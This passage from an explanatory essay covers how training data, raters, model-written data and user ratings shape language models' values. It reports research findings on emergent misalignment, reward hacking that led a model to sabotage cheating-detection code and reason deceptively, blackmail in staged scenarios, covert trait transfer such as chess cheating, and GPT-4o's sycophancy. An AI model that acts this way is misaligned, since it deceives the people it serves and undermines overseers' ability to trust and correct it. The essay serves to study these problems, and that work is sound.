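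Some work and discussions never enter a workplace archive. Spirit's schedule lists over a million time cards, but a time card doesn't record work done after clocking out, or the care at home that lets someone work a late shift. A tester could ask a model for a staffing plan and check whether it allows paid time for breaks, handovers and cleaning up. Union tactics are probably missing too, since members have little reason to discuss them on systems their employer can read. The archive may contain management's preparations for pay talks but not the union's. A test could have an employee in a unionised workplace ask about a sudden change to their hours, and count how often the model mentions the union or the collective agreement.

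People outside the company are harder to include in a test because its author may overlook them too. Residents under a flight path, for example, rarely appear in an airline's chats except as a source of complaints to manage. The coverage test that Yang, Wenger and So used for creative tasks could help. For a decision about night flights, residents, passengers, crew and managers would each say what matters.

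The choice of companies could matter as much as their records. Closing start-ups and a bankrupt airline are not representative of working life. *Whale Fall* reasonably asks whether the habits of a failed business are the best preparation for success. The greater concern for a model's values may be that records from a company running out of money contain a great deal about cutting costs.

### Evidence from training on bad behaviour

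Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't disclose them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended violence or said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

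One comparison model was trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that users had requested for a security class. Neither showed the same broad change, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model that did change seems to have learned something from the context, in which an assistant was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that an internal pattern associated with villainous characters became more active in such models, and that training on a few hundred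 good examples could largely undo the misalignment.

In the experiments above, researchers wrote or selected the bad answers. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model instead learned during training that cheating was rewarded. The researchers first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that means success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked.

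As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour on unrelated tests worsened. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses to questions about its goals. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. As with the security class, the effect changed when the context made the act legitimate. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%.

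None of this shows that ordinary office records corrupt a model. In the fine-tuning experiments, nearly every example was bad in the same way, and the model was trained on those examples last. An office archive is mostly routine messages about meeting times, passwords and spreadsheets. Any deceit in it would be a small part of a varied collection, and other training would follow. When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad advice in the training data, broad misalignment appeared only once a substantial share of the examples were bad.

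A small share of the training data can still change a narrower norm. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with AI clerks, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to make a model favour profit over a charter of fairness. Those examples concerned the same choice that the researchers later tested, so the experiment supports a worry about specific business habits more than one about broad misalignment. The usual tests for emergent misalignment would probably miss such habits, because a model that is slightly too loyal to management may not give the alarming answers those tests are designed to detect.

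The Anthropic experiment is more relevant to simulated workplaces than to the emails used to build them. If a grader marks an expense report as complete because the right file exists, even when the file is empty, a model can learn that deception is rewarded. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks with weak graders, so their results can't show how often this happens in commercial training. But the results suggest that a badly designed grader poses a greater risk to a model's values than a large collection of routine emails.

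### The people who write and grade the tasks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for this work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company found them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants labelled sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote their own, and the researchers favoured people whose judgements agreed with theirs. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

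The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from a mixture of preferences. They also followed instructions that a description of the workforce alone would not reveal. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations.

Today's workforce is larger and more specialised. In October 2025, Mercor claimed to have more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and $1.5 million a day in total. If these figures are right, the contractors work about 17,600 paid hours a day, an average of 35 minutes each, so many must work little or not at all on a given day. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had recruited more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial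 models. A chatbot interviewed applicants, who then took tests on accounts and modelling.

Some companies want both the records and the people who made them. The data company micro1 bid $12.5 million for part of Spirit Airlines' operational data, according to its page *Resources for former Spirit employees*, which also advertises opportunities for the airline's former staff. A former scheduler could explain why a crew change that looked wasteful in the records was necessary, which would make a task based on those records more realistic and its grading fairer.

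OpenAI chose its 2022 contractors partly for their sensitivity to the concerns of different groups, while the bankers' tests checked their expertise in finance. Experts should catch more factual errors, but people from one profession may share its blind spots. A banker who writes a marking scheme for a factory purchase will probably deduct points for missing a hidden debt, but may not think to deduct any for missing how closing the factory would affect the town.

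A developer could measure this by asking bankers and local union negotiators to write separate marking schemes for the same purchases, then training one copy of a model with each scheme. If the copy trained with the negotiators' scheme mentioned jobs more often in new cases, the marking scheme would be the cause, since the archive and the tasks were identical.

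## What models learn from text written by other models

Hiring bankers or union negotiators to write marking schemes is slow and expensive, and developers increasingly give such work to models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists four jobs that models now do in training other models: writing training text, filtering pretraining data, labelling preferences and judging answers. Each job lets one model's tendencies influence another's. Developers want some of that influence and have published fairly detailed accounts of how they produce it. But experiments since 2025 show that other tendencies can pass from one model to another unnoticed, even through lists of numbers.

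### Whose values enter, and when

A developer can use a model to rewrite existing text for pretraining, for example by turning a rambling forum thread about mould into a clear article. The developer's instructions and the rewriting model determine which of the posters' opinions survive. If the model drops a complaint about the landlord as venting, the article may read better but omit the thread's most useful point.

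In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers collected from another, the teacher, which is often the stronger model. The teacher's answers are shaped by values it learned from its own pretraining text, raters and graders, possibly at another company. The student's developer chooses the questions and throws out answers it dislikes, but nobody has to write down which values a good answer should reflect.

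A developer can also start from written principles and have a model produce documents, conversations or judgements that fit them. The principles reflect their writers' values, and the model adds its own leanings when it applies a phrase like "be honest" to a case the writers never considered. Real datasets mix these methods. For example, a developer may well ask a strong model to rewrite its own answers according to a list of rules.

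### From a written principle to a training example

Anthropic popularised training from written principles with *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used a short list of them. The model answered harmful requests, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite each answer, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. These choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness in preference training, but people still rated helpfulness.

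In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles in Claude's constitution with a long document that explains the reasons behind each priority. Anthropic says Claude uses this constitution to generate several kinds of training data: documents about it, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for feedback on the text, so their leanings could have shaped the constitution before any model used it.

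*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one dataset in enough detail to show where values enter it. The researchers wanted Claude to behave better in staged scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. They split Claude's constitution into sections, which Claude used to draft and improve requests from people facing an ethical problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Claude then answered each request under an extra instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match that section. The researchers removed the extra instruction before training, so the model learned to give such answers without it.

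Training on this dataset cut Claude Sonnet 4's bad behaviour in the scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Skipping the improvement of the requests raised the figure only to 2%, within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite, in which a model interpreted the constitution, raised it to 19%. Most of the benefit therefore came from that rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the writer because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

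Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers had the assistant explain its ethical reasons in such examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

The same team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, similar to the synthetic documents Tice and colleagues used in pretraining. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than those in which such effects faded.

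### How closely models follow the documents

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations, each aimed at a particular clause, to test models' compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since every prompt counts equally and most are simple, everyday requests. OpenAI has also revised the Spec since it trained the older models.

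GPT-4o looks far worse in *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI. It failed 70.7% of the Model Spec's hard constraints that applied to it, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Claude's constitution. This test was harder than OpenAI's because it included prompts that pressured the model to break a rule and left out 88 rules about prohibited content, the kind that leading models follow most reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers, and its developer, Anthropic, wrote one of the two documents. When Rhodes and Singer rescored the answers with judges from two other companies, one model's overall score varied by as much as 22 points, but the models stayed in the same order, so the ranking is better evidence than the 70.7% figure.

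Rhodes and Singer also tested models on other companies' documents. A model that had learned its own developer's particular principles should do better on that developer's document than its general ability would predict. They found no clear advantage of this kind after allowing for the difficulty of each document. The two documents may share many requirements, so training on either would help with both.

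Anthropic's models have done well in other audits. *SpecEval* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adherence to Claude's constitution averaged 84%, the highest in that study, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high. But Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character in the constitution.

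Perfect adherence to these documents wouldn't settle every question either, because they leave some open. The stress test of value conflicts that Anthropic published in 2025 found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading. In those cases, the model that writes the training examples has to pick a reading, and readers can't tell from the published specification which one it picked.

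### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and threw out any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. *Nature* published a later version of the study in April 2026.

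Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

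The control with a different base model shows that this wasn't an ordinary code that any reader could learn. When the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model, the preference for owls did not transfer, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recall. (Three of them also worked on the original study.)

Part of the signal can simply be how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) built sequences of random numbers that matched a biased teacher's output only in these frequencies. The sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models but 5–36% in OLMo models, so the order and context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

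Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. The explanation also held for code and paraphrased text, which suggests that a model rewriting a document can add traces of itself beyond its choice of words.

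### What happens in one training step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and extra training has changed the teacher's by a small amount, d. The student now learns to copy the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If J describes how those outputs respond to a small change in each parameter, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

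Δ = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives d · Δ = η|Jd|², which can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly along it whenever the copied outputs reveal any of that change. The subject of the inputs makes no difference to this result.

A toy example with two parameters, a and b, shows how training a student model on a teacher's numbers can change an unrelated preference. Each model's number output is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Both models start with a and b at 0. Extra training raises the teacher's a to 1 and b to 2, so its number output becomes 3. When the student is trained to match that output with a learning rate of 0.1, its first step raises a and b by 0.3 each. This increases its preference for owls, although the training compared only numbers.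 If the student's number output were a − b instead, copying the 3 would raise a but lower b, reducing its preference for owls.

The theorem covers the overall direction of one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it doesn't guarantee the direction of later steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested those later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and copied only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

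Over 100 runs, the students averaged 55% on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. About 78% of training steps moved the student very slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that effect from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong causal evidence for the mechanism, though in a network much simpler than a language model.

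### Shared base models in commercial training

Tang and colleagues separately varied the things a teacher model and a student model can have in common. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how many students favoured that animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
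|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These are Pythia models, paired with OLMo in the last row. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it was usually weak without one. Most of the models had well under a billion parameters, and the medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls.

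Commercial pipelines can easily meet the condition. In the constitution experiments, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples it had written. The procedure resembles the owl experiment, since the model wrote the examples under an instruction that the researchers removed before training. The transfer in the constitution experiments was deliberate, but the same process could pass on a habit nobody intended. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether any of the earlier GPT models that generated data for GPT-6 Astra shares a base model with it, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to its case.

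Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it depended heavily on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% when the test had no instruction. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

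Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that smaller ones transferred more. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. The need for more data is not very reassuring, because developers can generate enormous amounts of text.

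Feng and colleagues also warn that direct questions can miss the effect. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

A preference for owls is an unusually simple trait, but Dubiński and colleagues have transferred more complicated ones between copies of the same model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Both students learned from their teachers' probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information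 than the finished text. A developer that has only the text may therefore see weaker transfer.

### Why filters miss omissions

Most distillation uses ordinary answers rather than random numbers, and these are hard to filter effectively. Feng and colleagues also studied a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that favours the United Kingdom, for example, answers everyday requests. The researchers delete every answer that refers to the country, then use a judge model told about the preference to remove answers with even subtle signs of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. It can also pass between model families, apparently because some traces of meaning survive the filter. People and judge models can often spot these traces by reading the data.

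A biased selection can also transmit a preference without a model writing anything. Another method that Feng and colleagues tested, logit-linear selection, starts with an existing set of preferred and rejected answers and scores each pair by

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

Here π is a model's probability for an answer, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt p, and s is an instruction such as "You love owls." Suppose both answers are equally likely without the instruction, but the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one with it. The pair then scores log 2, or 0.69. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can move a student towards the preference, even though every pair was already in the dataset. Reddit votes shaped GPT-3's training mix in a similar way.

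A filter can search for mentions of owls or the United Kingdom, but omissions are harder to find. For example, a teacher model might answer thousands of questions about damp flats without ever mentioning the landlord's duties. Each answer would be polite and accurate, so it would pass every check for false or offensive statements. The student would learn to recommend a dehumidifier by imitation, whether or not it shares a base model with the teacher. If several companies' models learn from the same teacher, this could also contribute to the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found. Repeated training on model-written text may narrow the range of answers further.

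To find the omission, the developer would need to compare the answers with outside advice, and a judge model might not help if it learned from the same teacher. The subliminal learning experiments don't show how easily omissions spread through unrelated data, because they measured things students did, such as naming an animal or cheating. A researcher could test this by training a teacher to leave out landlords' duties, distilling its answers to questions about cooking, and counting how often the student's housing advice mentions the landlord. If the teacher left the duties out only when the user seemed poor, a tester would also have to guess that condition, as with French and women's names.

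Refusals are easier to find, but removing them can leave gaps in the training data. If a developer deletes every answer in which the teacher declined to discuss assisted dying, the student won't copy those refusals directly, but it may have no examples on the subject. Its behaviour there would then depend on its earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude 4's blackmail to a similar gap.

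In some forms of distillation, the teacher writes no text for a developer to filter. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. Tang and colleagues found that this transferred preferences more consistently than training on numbers the teacher wrote, even with the preferred animal's name screened out of the text. A developer would have to inspect the probabilities too, or test the finished student.

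### The case for written principles

Web text also teaches norms, but nobody chose its overall mix to show how an assistant should behave. A constitution has identifiable authors and sentences that critics can dispute. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight of AI above its broader ethics, because training might give a model flawed values without anyone noticing. Someone who thinks this gives the company too much power can argue against the passage that says so. If a model had absorbed the same priority from millions of web pages, its source would be much harder to find.

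Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to reuse, so a researcher could change a passage, train an open model on each version, and compare the effects. The company argues that publishing the text helps people tell intended from unintended behaviour. Users have grounds to call it a failure when Claude breaks a published rule, but they have no definite standard for judging a model without stated rules.

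That argument works only if people can also find out how well the model follows the text. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they train models to follow a spec and report how closely the models follow it. Anthropic acknowledges a "gap between intention and reality", and its constitution doesn't fully cover some specialised models. Publishing the constitution also doesn't reveal the examples Claude wrote from it, which would show how a model interpreted an ambiguous rule.

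A tenants' association that wants chatbots to mention landlords' duties could ask Anthropic to include a sentence about legal rights in Claude's constitution. The association would then have to test the next model's housing advice to learn whether the sentence had any effect.

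## What training on user conversations and ratings teaches

Developers also train models on users' conversations and ratings, so a tenant who clicks thumbs-down on advice that left out the landlord's duties may influence the next model. Whether the developer uses that rating depends on the company, the type of account and a privacy setting. The rating's effect is harder to predict, since people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users, and partly blamed user ratings.

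### Whose conversations count

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon may keep conversations to improve its AI models.

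Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt this default. It had previously trained on chats only if users opted in. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) gave existing Free, Pro and Max users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training. Anthropic keeps new chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. The company described the change as giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but users who click through without changing anything now contribute their chats, which they would not have done before.

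The 2026 policies keep this arrangement. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March, says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, according to its Gemini notice as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats, in its summary of July's changes, that users can control whether their conversations are used to improve its models.

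Opting out of training may not cover conversations the user has rated. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Under the July 2026 policy, as ConductAtlas summarises it, an opt-out does not apply to submitted feedback, and Google's notice has a similar exception. A user who opts out can therefore still contribute the few chats they liked or disliked enough to rate.

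Few people seem to opt out. In a survey of 211 chatbot users, only 7% had done so (cited in Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*). The exemption for business customers probably matters much more. By default, OpenAI excludes data from its business, university and healthcare workspaces, and from the API that other companies use to build on its models. Google says it needs permission to train its general models on the contents of Workspace, its office software (*Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*).

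Suppose users ask a chatbot for feedback on their writing in 1,000 conversations, 400 from business accounts and 600 from personal ones. Users would prefer blunt criticism to encouragement in 70% of the business conversations and 40% of the personal ones, or 52% overall. Exempting business accounts removes 400 conversations and lowers that share to 40%. If 7% of personal users then opt out, another 42 conversations are lost. Even if users wanted bluntness in all 42, the share would fall only to 35%.

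These numbers are invented, and office workers may not be blunter than anyone else. But they use chatbots for different things, and the exemption means that a model learns what counts as a good answer mostly from people using personal accounts. Companies have a good reason to want the exemption. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes executives who worry that their trade secrets could reach competitors. Both developers say they don't train on enterprise data, though many of the security experts Forlini describes suspect that the developers can learn from customers in subtler ways.

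Companies also differ in how they treat teenagers' chats. When King and colleagues checked, Microsoft excluded chats from signed-in users under 18, Google used teenagers' chats only if they opted in, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18. OpenAI and Meta accepted teenagers without saying they handled their chats differently, so King and colleagues think it likely that both train on them. One company's model could therefore learn what makes a helpful answer to a homework question partly from 15-year-olds' chats, while another's learns it entirely from adults' chats.

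### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how user ratings were used in an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

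In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several things, such as whether it is correct, safe and likely to please users. The weight of each score affects which answers training makes more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how a fault like this can appear suddenly. When a user asks about a weak business plan, the primary reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 4 and 9.

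| Weight of the thumbs reward (invented numbers) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Frank |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 | Frank |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once the thumbs reward's weight passes 2/7, or about 29%. A developer who tested the reward at 20% would see the frank answer still scoring higher and might conclude that the new reward was safe. If another change then reduced the primary reward's weight, the flattering answer could come out ahead, even though each change had looked harmless when tested separately. OpenAI says that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

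OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before releasing the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Expert testers chatted with the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns and launched the update.

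This trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up clicks by flattering people should do well by that measure. The users' approval was therefore weak evidence that the update was good. A test with a known right answer, such as asking the model to assess a business plan with an obvious flaw, would have been more informative.

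The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was not only flattering people but also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

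OpenAI plausibly blames the thumbs reward but hasn't proved that it was at fault. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published it within a week of the reversal. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI could have separated these causes by repeating the training with one change removed at a time, as in the experiments with data recipes. It has not reported doing so, and no outsider has the ratings needed to try.

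### Whether preferences are to blame

Sycophancy is usually explained as a result of preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found the behaviour in five AI assistants, and found that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Training on those preferences would then teach a model to flatter. If that is the main cause, preference training should make a model much more sycophantic than it was before.

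Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three tests on three small families of open models, using checkpoints from each main stage of training. The first test measures how often a model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question becomes incorrect after the user argues for a wrong answer. In the second, on opinions, users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The third, on advice, measures how often a model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

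| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to arguments | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
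| Sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The biggest jumps were on the advice test, between the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoint.

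The 92% figure slightly overstates the result because it measures from zero, which isn't the natural baseline for every test. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's view would still agree with it about half the time. Measured from 50%, Tülu's fine-tuned checkpoint had 83% of the lean toward the user's view that it showed after preference training, while OLMo's had only 68% of its final lean. Most of OLMo's later increase came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Even so, sycophancy was well established in these models before preference training began.

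Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly samples of the training text activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In each family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all for fine-tuning.

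This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain invented characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a pleasant tone. Adding the direction to the final OLMo model barely increased sycophancy in its written answers. However, in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the direction more than the rejected ones did.

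Human preferences could also have entered earlier, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. A model trained on a sycophantic model's answers will look sycophantic before it sees any ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their results are good evidence that the preference stage isn't to blame in these particular models, but human ratings may still have taught the habit to an earlier model. None of the models they studied was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from hundreds of millions of users, as GPT-4o was.

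### Why base models look sycophantic in one study and not in another

A month before that paper, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reported that base models largely keep their answers when a user objects. But in the table above, base models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time. Both studies tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, so differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement.

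Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. They read the probability that a model assigned to each letter, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and separated two things that a simple count of changed answers mixes together. A model's lead is how strongly it preferred its own answer, a, to the suggested one, x, before it saw the suggestion:

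lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model adopts x only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 20%. The natural log of the ratio between them is 1.1. After further training, the probabilities are 97% and 1%, and the log ratio is 4.6. If a user's suggestion of the wrong answer lowers the log ratio by 2 in both models, only the base model changes its answer. A tester who counted only changed answers would report that training had made the model more independent, although the suggestion influenced both models equally and training had only made the model more certain of the right answer.

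Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, as measured by how much a claim moved its answers. A professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and later training mostly kept that order. Ten comparisons between suggestions were repeated across model families and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the result pointed the same way before and after later training. Part of the effect isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing but had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

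Yao and colleagues then let the model answer before replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into fifths by the model's lead, which they used as a measure of certainty. The three base models they could measure gave up at most about 20% of their correct answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the most certain fifth. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers, and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

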